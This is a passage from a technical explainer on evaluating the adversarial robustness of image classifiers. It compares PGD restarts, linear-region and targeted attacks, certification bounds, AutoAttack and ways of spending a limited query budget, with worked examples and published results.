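Even with 10,000 restarts, a PGD curve can be wrong by tens of percentage points. Croce and colleagues compared PGD with an attack that uses the structure of ReLU networks, which apply the function max(0, z) at each hidden unit. Each unit outputs either zero or z unchanged. Within a region of inputs where no unit switches between the two, the whole network is linear, so finding the smallest change that causes a misclassification is a standard convex optimisation problem, which a computer can solve reliably.

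The attack starts from a misclassified point, samples another point near it, solves the problem in that point's region, and keeps the result if it is closer to the original image. On MNIST it checks up to 500 regions from each of five starting points. It needs no gradient steps across regions, so it can't get stuck on a local peak the way PGD does.

For each attack, Croce and colleagues calculated how far its accuracy was above the lowest accuracy that any of their attacks achieved at the same ε. The table gives the average over three networks and five ε, with the largest single difference in brackets, in percentage points:

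| Dataset | PGD, 1 start | PGD, 10,000 starts | Linear-region attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 23.7 (78.0) | 10.1 (50.4) | 0.5 (5.0) |
| German traffic signs | 3.6 (16.0) | 2.4 (12.6) | 0 (0) |
| CIFAR-10 | 6.9 (22.8) | 5.2 (20.4) | 0.6 (1.4) |

Restarts removed a little over half of PGD's known error on MNIST, a third on traffic signs and a quarter on CIFAR-10. The linear-region attack's zeros for traffic signs mean only that it was always the best attack tested, so its own error is unknown.

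FAB later showed that this error can be large. Both papers give identical figures for the linear-region attack on the ℓ∞-trained MNIST network, so they evidently used the same network and images. Their results under ℓ2 can therefore go side by side:

| ℓ2 ε | PGD, 1 start | PGD, 10,000 starts | Linear-region attack | FAB, 100 starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.4% | 87.8% | 73.6% | 65.4% |
| 1.5 | 88.6% | 74.8% | 25.8% | 12.2% |
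| 2 | 81.2% | 53.6% | 3.2% | 0.2% |
| 2.5 | 75.8% | 24.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| 3 | 65.8% | 6.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

At ε = 1.5, the linear-region attack was the best available in 2019, but it overestimated robust accuracy by at least 13.6 points. At ε = 2.5 and 3, the true robust accuracy is zero, because FAB reduced accuracy to zero. At ε = 2.5, PGD therefore overestimated it by 75.8 points with one start and by 24.8 points with 10,000.

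The size of the drop in accuracy from restarts does not reliably indicate how much error remains. Restarts lowered accuracy most at ε = 3, by 59.4 points, and left an error of 6.4 points. At ε = 1.5, they lowered it by only 13.8 points and left an error of at least 62.6 points, probably because most of the vulnerable images had such a low chance of breaking in any one PGD run that even 10,000 runs failed to break them.

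### Exact verification and certified curves

When no attack reaches zero, finding the remaining error requires a proof. Exact verification checks every linear region instead of a sample. For a very small example, suppose the attacker can change a single number by δ, and the correct label's lead over the other label is

$$m(\delta) = 3 + \max(0,\delta) - 3\max(0,\delta-2)$$

There are two units and three regions. The lead is 3 when δ is below 0, 3 + δ when δ is between 0 and 2, and 9 − 2δ when δ is above 2, so it reaches zero at δ = 4.5. A verifier that solves all three cases proves that every change smaller than 4.5 is safe.

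PGD does worse on the same function. At ε = 5 it succeeds only if it starts above 2, which happens with probability 30%. The gradient is zero at every negative starting point, so PGD's chance of success stays below 50% however large ε becomes. On a network like this, restarts would keep lowering the curve even at large ε.

Exact verification is impractical for large networks because they have too many regions. A network with n units can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off, and the largest network that Croce and colleagues attacked had more than 2.8 million units. Verifiers can pose the search as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem with a yes-or-no variable for each unit that could switch, and rule out many combinations at once. Finding the smallest harmful change is still NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently. A verifier that finishes either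 proves an image safe or finds a change that the attack missed, which closes the gap.

Cheaper proofs settle for a lower bound on each distance. One common bound divides the correct label's lead by a Lipschitz constant L, an upper limit on how fast that lead can change as the input moves:

$$R(x) = \frac{F_y(x) - \max_{j\neq y}F_j(x)}{L}$$

Here F_y is the correct label's score and the F_j are the other labels' scores. In the small example the lead starts at 3 and can't fall faster than 2 per unit, so the certified distance is 3/2 = 1.5, a third of the true 4.5. The bound is loose because it assumes the lead falls at its fastest rate from the start.

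Deep networks make it even looser. A simple way to get L is to multiply the limits for the individual layers. If this adds an unnecessary factor of 1.5 at each of ten layers, the certified distance is about 58 times too small.

The true accuracy curve lies between the certified accuracy curve and the attack's curve, provided that both describe the same classifier and images. Suppose a proof method certifies each input in the ten-input example out to exactly a third of its true distance. It certifies 60% accuracy at 1/255, where the true accuracy is 80%, but only 10% at 4/255, where the true accuracy is 60%. Both bounds meet the true curve at ε = 0, and the gap between them is usually widest at intermediate values of ε, where restarts also have their largest effect.

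### Rejecting a model from a cheap curve

Scionis and colleagues propose a way to save computation when comparing models. Suppose an evaluator has tested an established defence, A, with 12,000 queries per image and wants to know whether a new defence, B, is better. The evaluator first attacks B with 4,000 queries per image. If B's curve is already below A's at every ε, the evaluator rejects B without running the other 8,000.

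In their example, which uses ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, the rule rejects C9, which was trained against three norms, in favour of C6, which was trained against ℓ∞. At 8/255, C9 has 36.0% accuracy after 4,000 queries and C6 has 66.7% after 12,000. The 12,000-query attack continues the 4,000-query runs and adds more, so it keeps every earlier success and cannot raise C9's curve. The rule therefore correctly predicts that C9 will have the lower curve when both models have had 12,000 queries.

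Scionis and colleagues go further and conclude that C9 is less robust than C6 at every perturbation size. The rule doesn't prove this, because C6's curve is also an upper bound. Write ρ̂ for measured accuracy and ρ for true accuracy. The evaluator knows that

$$\rho_B \le \hat\rho_B^{\,4k} < \hat\rho_A^{\,12k} \quad\text{and}\quad \rho_A \le \hat\rho_A^{\,12k}$$

and neither statement limits how far ρ_A is below its measured value.

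The rule can go wrong on the MNIST networks if it is applied at a single ε. In the FAB paper's PGD results at an ℓ2 ε of 2.5, the ℓ2-trained network has 45.6% accuracy after one start and the ℓ∞-trained network has 49.6% after ten, so the rule would reject the ℓ2-trained network. But the ℓ∞-trained network's true accuracy at that ε is zero, so the ℓ2-trained network can't be worse there. The rule as Scionis and colleagues state it would not reject the ℓ2-trained network, because that network's curve is higher at ε = 1, 1.5 and 2. With curves of a different shape, though, it could make the same mistake.

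A proof that A is better needs a lower bound on A's accuracy. If c_A is A's certified accuracy, the condition is

$$\hat\rho_B^{\,4k}(\varepsilon) < c_A(\varepsilon) \le \rho_A(\varepsilon)$$

Certifying C6 on slightly more than 36% of the images, far below its measured 66.7%, would be enough to settle its comparison with C9 at ε = 8/255.

Without one, the evaluator has to judge whether A's measured accuracy could be wrong by more than the gap. C6's accuracy would have to fall by more than 30 points to close the gap, but AutoAttack also left it at 66.5%. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their own attacks all rely on gradients and may not evaluate models with masked gradients faithfully. AutoAttack includes Square, which doesn't use gradients, so its agreement with their attacks makes a 30-point error unlikely.

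Smaller gaps between models are less reliable, and how much less depends on the norm. On the 13 networks held out from the attack's design, going from 4,000 to 12,000 queries lowered accuracy at the standard ε by at most 0.6 points under ℓ∞ and 3.2 points under ℓ1. Most of the extra queries under these two norms were spent on restarts. Changing the attack can lower accuracy more. On one ImageNet network under ℓ2, the established attack AutoAttack gave 20.3% accuracy and the 12,000-query combination gave 15.5%, so AutoAttack's estimate was at least 4.8 points too high. A lead of two or three points in that setting is not a sound reason to call the lower-scoring model less robust.

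## How should a limited attack budget be spent?

An evaluator with limited compute usually gets the lowest curve by first making a single run work well, then repeating it only on the inputs it hasn't broken, and switching to a different attack once repeats rarely break anything new. Restarts are easy to add, but putting the whole budget into them leaves no compute for longer runs, a different loss function or runs that aim at a particular wrong label.

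### Counting the cost

The usual unit of cost is the query, one forward or one backward pass through the model. If an attack takes K steps per run and c queries per step, and makes Rⱼ runs at the j-th of J values of ε, the cost per image is

$$Q = \sum_{j=1}^{J} c\,K\,R_j$$

For PGD, c is 2 because each step takes one forward and one backward pass. Ten runs of 100 steps at each of five values of ε therefore require 10,000 passes per image, or ten million for 1,000 images.

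Other attacks have a different c, which counting only steps would hide. Square, the random-search attack, needs only forward passes, so its c is 1. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, averaged 20 gradients at every step when they attacked models with random outputs, which raises c to 40.

Attacking only the inputs that are still classified correctly reduces the number of runs needed. Take the earlier example of 100 inputs, of which 40 break in every run, 20 break with probability 0.2 per run, 10 break with probability 0.01 per run, and 30 never break. Attacking every input ten times would take 1,000 runs. If the evaluator drops each input after the first success, the average falls to about 525 runs, 300 of them on the inputs that never break. With up to 100 runs per input, the total falls from 10,000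 to about 3,770 on average.

Later runs also take more attacks to break each additional input. In this example, the average is about 29 attacks in runs 2 to 10 and about 430 in runs 11 to 100.

Robust models take the most queries to test. Scionis and colleagues report that AutoAttack used 192 queries per image under ℓ∞ on a CIFAR-10 model with no robust accuracy at 8/255, and 6,687 on a model with 67.8% robust accuracy. Their other ℓ∞ results lie close to a straight line between these two, with about 96 more queries for each additional percentage point of robust accuracy.

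Minimum-norm attacks can't make this saving. After they break an image, they keep searching for a smaller change, so they use their full budget on every image.

### Longer runs or more runs?

*Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (September 2026) shows how much the length of each run can matter. It covers 42 pretrained vision encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of features for other systems to use. The researchers kept each encoder fixed, trained a linear classifier on its features for 100 ImageNet classes, and attacked 994 images. They compared PGD runs of 10 steps with runs of 200, both with five restarts at each of two step sizes.

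The encoder ViT-B/16 survived the attack on 60.1% of the images it had classified correctly with 10 steps, but on only 8.4% with 200. The same increase in steps lowered the figure for another encoder, DINO ViT-S/16, by only 2.0 points. These figures are not ordinary robust accuracies, because an image counted as broken only if the label closest to the correct one before the attack overtook it. But the researchers found the same pattern when they ran Auto-PGD against any wrong label. Going from 10 steps to 100 lowered the figure for one ConvNeXt encoder from 55.5% to 28.0%, and for DINO ViT-S/16 from 81.6% to 80.5%.

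The longer PGD attack raised the compute for the whole pool from 2.15 to 41.03 GPU-hours. (An appendix gives the same two numbers as the range for individual encoders. A 19-fold rise is about what 20 times as many steps should cost, which fits the first reading better.)

Part of the explanation may be that the short runs took too few steps to search well. The smaller step size was ε/10, so ten steps could move an image at most ε, half the width of the permitted region. Restarts only partly make up for this, because every new run also stops after ten steps.

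The study doesn't show that extra steps are a better use of compute than extra restarts, though. The researchers didn't test ten steps with 100 restarts, which would have taken the same compute as 200 steps with five restarts. On the network from *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, by contrast, restarts probably lowered accuracy more than extra steps did.

The encoder study also used very small perturbations. The main tests used ε = 0.25 under ℓ2, a twelfth of the usual value for ImageNet, and the ℓ∞ tests used 0.375/255, less than a tenth of the usual 4/255. None of the 42 encoders was adversarially trained. The researchers tested four robust encoders separately, and none lost any accuracy when the steps increased from 10 to 200. But such networks easily withstand an ε this small, so ten steps could still be far too few at 4/255.

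Extra steps can also be wasted if their size is wrong. Croce and Hein ran PGD for 1,000 steps on adversarially trained networks, with seven fixed step sizes between ε/100 and 2ε. The loss levelled off after a few steps unless the steps were extremely small, and those didn't give better final results. Auto-PGD starts with steps of 2ε and halves them when progress slows, and it kept benefiting from larger budgets. Its schedule depends on the planned length of the run, so the first 100 steps of a 1,000-step run are not equivalent to a complete 100-step run, and an evaluator who wants a longer run has to start again.

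Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, suggest tuning the loss, step size and update rule with a single run, then adding as many restarts as the compute allows. In a year of testing, they never found a model on which the popular choice, cross-entropy loss with fixed steps of about ε/10, was the best setting. Tuning first makes sense because a badly tuned run takes as much compute to repeat as a good one.

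### Finding fragile models with a short attack

Someone who has run a short attack on many models may have the budget to run a long one on only a few. In the encoder study, a model's accuracy after the short attack had no relation to how much it lost later, so choosing the models with the highest accuracy would not have been a good way to find those that lost the most. The rank correlation was −0.006, where 1 means identical orderings and 0 means unrelated ones.

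The researchers propose a different measure, which they call drift. It compares how far two attacks reduce the correct label's lead over its closest rival. One attack takes a single step of size ε along the gradient, and the other is PGD:

$$\text{drift} = \frac{D_{\text{PGD}} - D_{\text{one step}}}{L}$$

Here each D is the actual reduction in the lead, and L is the reduction that the gradient at the original image predicts for the single step. Suppose the lead is 6 and L is 4. The single step reduces the lead by 3, and ten steps of PGD reduce it by 5, so the drift is (5 − 3)/4 = 0.5. The image is still classified correctly, with a lead of 1, but the attack gained a lot by changing direction after the first step, and a longer run might reduce the lead further.

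Across encoders, median drift after ten steps had a rank correlation of 0.811 with later loss of accuracy. Seventeen of the 42 encoders lost at least 20 points when the attack continued to 200 steps. The 17 included all 11 of the encoders with the highest drift and five of the 11 that had looked most robust in the short attack. A random choice of 11 encoders would include 4.5 of the 17 on average.

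The result held on 11 encoders the researchers had set aside, with a correlation of 0.882. Encoders from the same family tend to behave alike, so the effective sample is smaller than 42, and the 95% interval for the main correlation runs from 0.42 to 0.95. Drift also becomes less informative as ε grows. At an ℓ∞ limit of 1/255, the correlation falls to 0.39, because ten steps already break about 94% of the images on a typical encoder, leaving few still to break.

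The same records can help choose which images to attack for longer. For each image that survived ten steps, the researchers computed a score equal to its drift minus its remaining lead, in units of L. Images that later broke scored higher than images that didn't in 82% of pairs. An evaluator could start the long attack with the highest-scoring images. If the evaluator skips the rest, the measured accuracy is still a valid upper bound, though it may be looser.

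### Aiming at each wrong label

Restarts of one attack all follow the same loss, which can push most of them towards a wrong label that no permitted change can reach. Suppose the attacker can shift one pixel value by δ, from −8 to +8, and the correct label leads label 1 by 10 − δ points and label 2 by 10 + 1.5δ points. Shifting the pixel to δ = +8 still leaves the correct label 2 points ahead of label 1, but shifting it to δ = −8 puts the correct label 2 points behind label 2, so the model is wrong.

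PGD commonly uses the margin loss, which is the score of the highest-scoring wrong label minus the score of the correct one. If a run starts at a positive δ, label 1 is the highest-scoring wrong label, so the run moves to +8 and fails. Only a run that starts at a negative δ succeeds, so two random starts find the error 75% of the time. Two targeted runs, one for each wrong label, always find it.

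Gowal and colleagues use an example of this kind to explain MultiTargeted, an attack that aims at a new wrong label on each restart. The loss for a run is the target's score minus the correct label's. For a linear model, this loss has no local maxima below the global one, so each run finds the best possible change to the input for its target. They prove that one run per wrong label is then enough to find the strongest attack. They also generated a million random linear classifiers with three labels and one input value. When only one wrong label was reachable, ordinary PGD with two restarts succeeded 92.4% of the time. With more labels, PGD's success rate fell as fewer of them were reachable, and a good classifier leaves few wrong labels reachable.

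The proof doesn't extend to deep networks in general, and Gowal and colleagues show that ordinary PGD can do better. Their results on the networks released by Mądry and colleagues were mixed. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, MultiTargeted lowered accuracy to 44.03%, compared with 44.51% for a carefully tuned PGD that used the same amount of computation. On MNIST, tuned PGD was slightly stronger, lowering accuracy to 88.21%, compared with 88.36% for MultiTargeted.

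Attacking every wrong label is practical with ten classes but takes too much compute with 1,000. Gowal and colleagues therefore suggest targeting only the wrong labels with the highest scores on the original image.

### Starting from different outputs

Random starting points can be far apart as images and still produce almost the same network outputs. Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, measured this on a robust CIFAR-10 model. The average distance between the network's output scores for two uniformly random starts was 0.38. Their method raised it to 6.41.

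The method picks a random weight between −1 and 1 for each label, then takes two gradient steps that increase the weighted sum of the scores. One restart might raise the scores for "cat" and "ship" and lower the one for "dog", while the next does the opposite. Ordinary PGD then starts from the resulting point. Tashiro and colleagues shortened the PGD run by two steps to keep the total number of gradient steps the same.

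The table compares attacks on Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network at an epsilon of 8/255. The query count is for an image on which every run fails, with two queries per step.

| Attack | Steps × runs | Queries | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, uniform starts | 20 × 20 | 800 | 46.06% |
| PGD, diversified starts | 20 × 20 | 800 | 44.45% |
| Tuned PGD | 1,000 × 180 | 360,000 | 44.51% |
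| MultiTargeted | 1,000 × 180 | 360,000 | 44.03% |
| Tuned PGD, diversified starts | 150 × 20 | 6,000 | 44.00% |

Diversifying the starting points lowered accuracy by 1.6 points with no extra computation. The resulting attack matched tuned PGD, which used 450 times as many queries. With longer runs, it also matched MultiTargeted with a sixtieth of the computation. Diversified starts helped less on other models, lowering accuracy by 1.2 points on an ImageNet model and 0.1 on MNIST.

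### Changing the loss

Two losses can rank the same changes to an input differently, so switching between them can help an attack escape a local maximum. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) tests PGD runs that switch losses partway through. Combining cross-entropy with the margin loss lowered accuracy by 1.05 points on average compared with using one loss throughout. The margin loss was the most reliable single loss, but cross-entropy did better on some models.

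Croce and Hein introduced a loss called the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which they designed to avoid failures caused by the scale of a network's scores. It divides the correct label's lead by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here z_y is the correct label's score, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. If the correct label scores 10 and the next two score 6 and 2, the loss is −4/8 = −0.5. Multiplying every score by 1,000 leaves the loss at −0.5, so DLR avoids the rounding problem that cross-entropy had on the ballot networks.

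The choice of loss can matter far more than any number of restarts. On one CIFAR-10 defence, Auto-PGD left accuracy at 89.48% with cross-entropy loss but reduced it to 0.00% with a version of the DLR loss aimed at nine wrong labels in turn.

### AutoAttack

AutoAttack combines these ideas in a fixed package that needs no tuning. Its standard version consists of:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, in one run.
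- Auto-PGD with DLR, aimed in turn at the nine wrong labels with the highest scores.
- FAB, the minimum-norm attack, aimed at the same nine labels.
- Square, with up to 5,000 queries.

Each run of the first three attacks takes 100 steps, and an image counts as broken if any attack breaks it. An earlier version used five random restarts for each gradient-based attack, and the paper's introduction still describes that setup.

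Croce and Hein compared nine targets with five restarts for Auto-PGD with DLR. Outside MNIST, the nine targets gave lower accuracy in 35 of 36 cases. The difference was 1.1 points on the CIFAR-10 network of Carmon and colleagues, and 12.5 points on the defence where it was largest. On MNIST, the restarts gave lower accuracy for six of nine models. The targeted attack used more compute, because its nine runs take 900 steps and the five restarts take 500. Four more restarts would probably close some of the small gaps, but they would be unlikely to close the 12.5-point one.

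Combining the four attacks protects against the failure of any one of them. Across 49 published models, cross-entropy Auto-PGD was up to 89 points worse than the best attack on the same model, Square up to 70, FAB up to 59, and targeted Auto-PGD up to 12. Different attacks also break different images. On one CIFAR-10 defence, the best single attack left accuracy at 31.19%, but all four together left it at 29.35%.

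AutoAttack gave lower accuracy than the original papers reported for 48 of the 49 models, by more than ten points for 13 of them. For the remaining model, accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.03 points higher than under a PGD evaluation with 180 restarts of 200 steps. On an image that survives the whole attack, that PGD evaluation uses 72,000 queries, while AutoAttack uses a little under 10,000.

### Dividing a fixed number of queries

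AutoAttack runs the same package of attacks for every model and every budget. AttackBench, a 2025 benchmark by Cinà, Rony and colleagues, instead compares minimum-norm attacks by giving each the same maximum number of queries. For each image, it takes the smallest distance that any attack in the pool found. These distances form the attack frontier, the lowest curve the pool can produce.

The Attack Optimality Index (AOI) measures how close an attack's curve comes to the frontier:

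$$\mathrm{AOI} = \frac{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_{\min} - \mathrm{Area}_{\text{attack}}}{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_{\min} - \mathrm{Area}_{\text{frontier}}}$$

Here ρ(0) is clean accuracy, ε_min is the ε at which the frontier reaches zero, and both areas cover ε from 0 to ε_min. An attack that never succeeds keeps the curve flat at clean accuracy and scores 0%, while one that matches the frontier scores 100%.

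An attack can have a high AOI and still be far off at one ε. In the ten-input example, ρ(0) is 90%, ε_min is 20/255 and the true area is 6.5/255. Suppose an attack is perfect except that it reports 8.5/255 for the inputs whose true distances are 5/255, 6/255 and 7/255. Its area is 7.25/255, and its AOI is (18 − 7.25)/(18 − 6.5), or 93%. But at 8/255 it gives an accuracy of 60%, and the true accuracy is 30%. The index also measures distance only from the best attacks in the pool, which may all miss the same changes.

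In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues used the AOI to decide how to divide a budget among several attacks. Their greedy method starts with no queries assigned. Each round, it increases one attack's share, in steps of 100 queries up to 1,000 per run, choosing the increase that raises the average AOI most per added query. It can assign queries to a restart only after assigning some to the attack's first run. Runs aimed at particular labels must start with the most likely wrong label and work down.

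They chose the division on 17 models and tested it on 13 others. The table shows how it spends 12,000 queries, and the mean AOI on the 13 unseen models with 4,000 and 12,000. (The ℓ0 means are averages of the figures they list for each model.)

| Norm | First runs | Restarts | Targeted runs | AOI at 4,000 | AOI at 12,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 1,800 | 5,000 | 5,200 | 97.1% | 99.3% |
| ℓ1 | 2,700 | 9,300 | 0 | 97.83% | 98.94% |
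| ℓ2 | 3,300 | 4,000 | 4,700 | 98.83% | 99.56% |
| ℓ∞ | 3,200 | 8,700 | 100 | 99.29% | 99.57% |

Under ℓ∞, almost three quarters of the budget goes to restarts of PDPGD and of the minimum-norm version of Auto-PGD with each of two losses. Tripling the budget raises the mean AOI by only 0.28 points, because the first 4,000 queries already bring the curves close to the frontier. The method gives restarts so many queries because little else in its pool would help more at that stage.

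This seems to conflict with Croce and Hein's finding that targeted runs beat restarts under ℓ∞, but the two tests differ in several ways, including run length and the use of minimum-norm attacks. Scionis and colleagues also optimised for the whole curve, while Croce and Hein measured accuracy at one ε. Neither result is a general rule for choosing between restarts and targeted runs, and the ℓ0 and ℓ2 rows suggest that a mixture is often best.

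On one ImageNet network, under ℓ∞ at 4/255, tripling the query budget of the greedy combinations lowered accuracy only slightly, from 33.7% with 4,000 queries to 33.6% with 8,000 and 33.1% with 12,000. AutoAttack lowered it to 32.2% with an average of 3,244 queries. AutoAttack had the advantage of working at a single ε and dropping images once it broke them, but the comparison still shows that a different set of attacks can find errors that the greedy combinations missed even with thousands more queries.

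### When to stop adding restarts

Restarts of one attack bring diminishing returns, and the formula for repeated runs shows why. If a single run breaks input i with probability pᵢ, the expected number of new breaks in run r is

$$\sum_i p_i\,(1-p_i)^{r-1}$$

No term in this sum can grow as r increases, so the next ten restarts will break, on average, no more inputs than the last ten did. An evaluator can use this to estimate how much compute the next break will take and compare it with the compute needed to try something else.

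Suppose 600 of 1,000 images have survived so far, and each run takes 100 steps, or 200 queries. Ten more restarts on the survivors would take about 1.2 million queries. If the last ten broke two images, the next break will probably take at least 600,000 queries. The evaluator picks 100 survivors at random and, for each one, aims one run at each of nine wrong labels, which takes at most 180,000 queries in total. If this breaks two images, it has used about 90,000 queries per break. Two successes are a small sample, but the difference is large enough to justify running the targeted attack on the other survivors.

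If a batch of restarts breaks no new images, we can put an upper limit on how many the next batch would break. Let P be the sum of pᵢ over the survivors. The probability that B runs all fail on every survivor is at most e^(−BP), which is below 5% if BP is more than 3. So after ten runs with no new breaks, we can be 95% confident that ten more would break at most three images on average, which would lower accuracy by at most 0.3 points on a test of 1,000 images. The confidence is lower if the evaluator tried many batches and stopped at the first empty one. The limit applies only to the next ten runs of the same attack.

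A practical procedure at each ε is:

1. Tune the loss and step size with one run on a sample of images.
2. Double the number of steps until doubling breaks few new images.
3. Add restarts in batches of five or ten, attacking only the survivors.
4. When a batch breaks almost nothing, change the loss, the target label or the way of choosing starting points. Also try an attack that doesn't use gradients.
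5. Stop when several different changes in a row have broken almost nothing.

Starting with the smallest ε lets the evaluator carry successes forward to the larger ones.

The evaluator should plot measured accuracy against the total number of queries and mark each point where the attack changed. The plot shows whether accuracy was still falling when the budget ran out, which a single final figure can't show. It also lets readers fairly compare two models that received different budgets by looking at their accuracies at the same number of queries.
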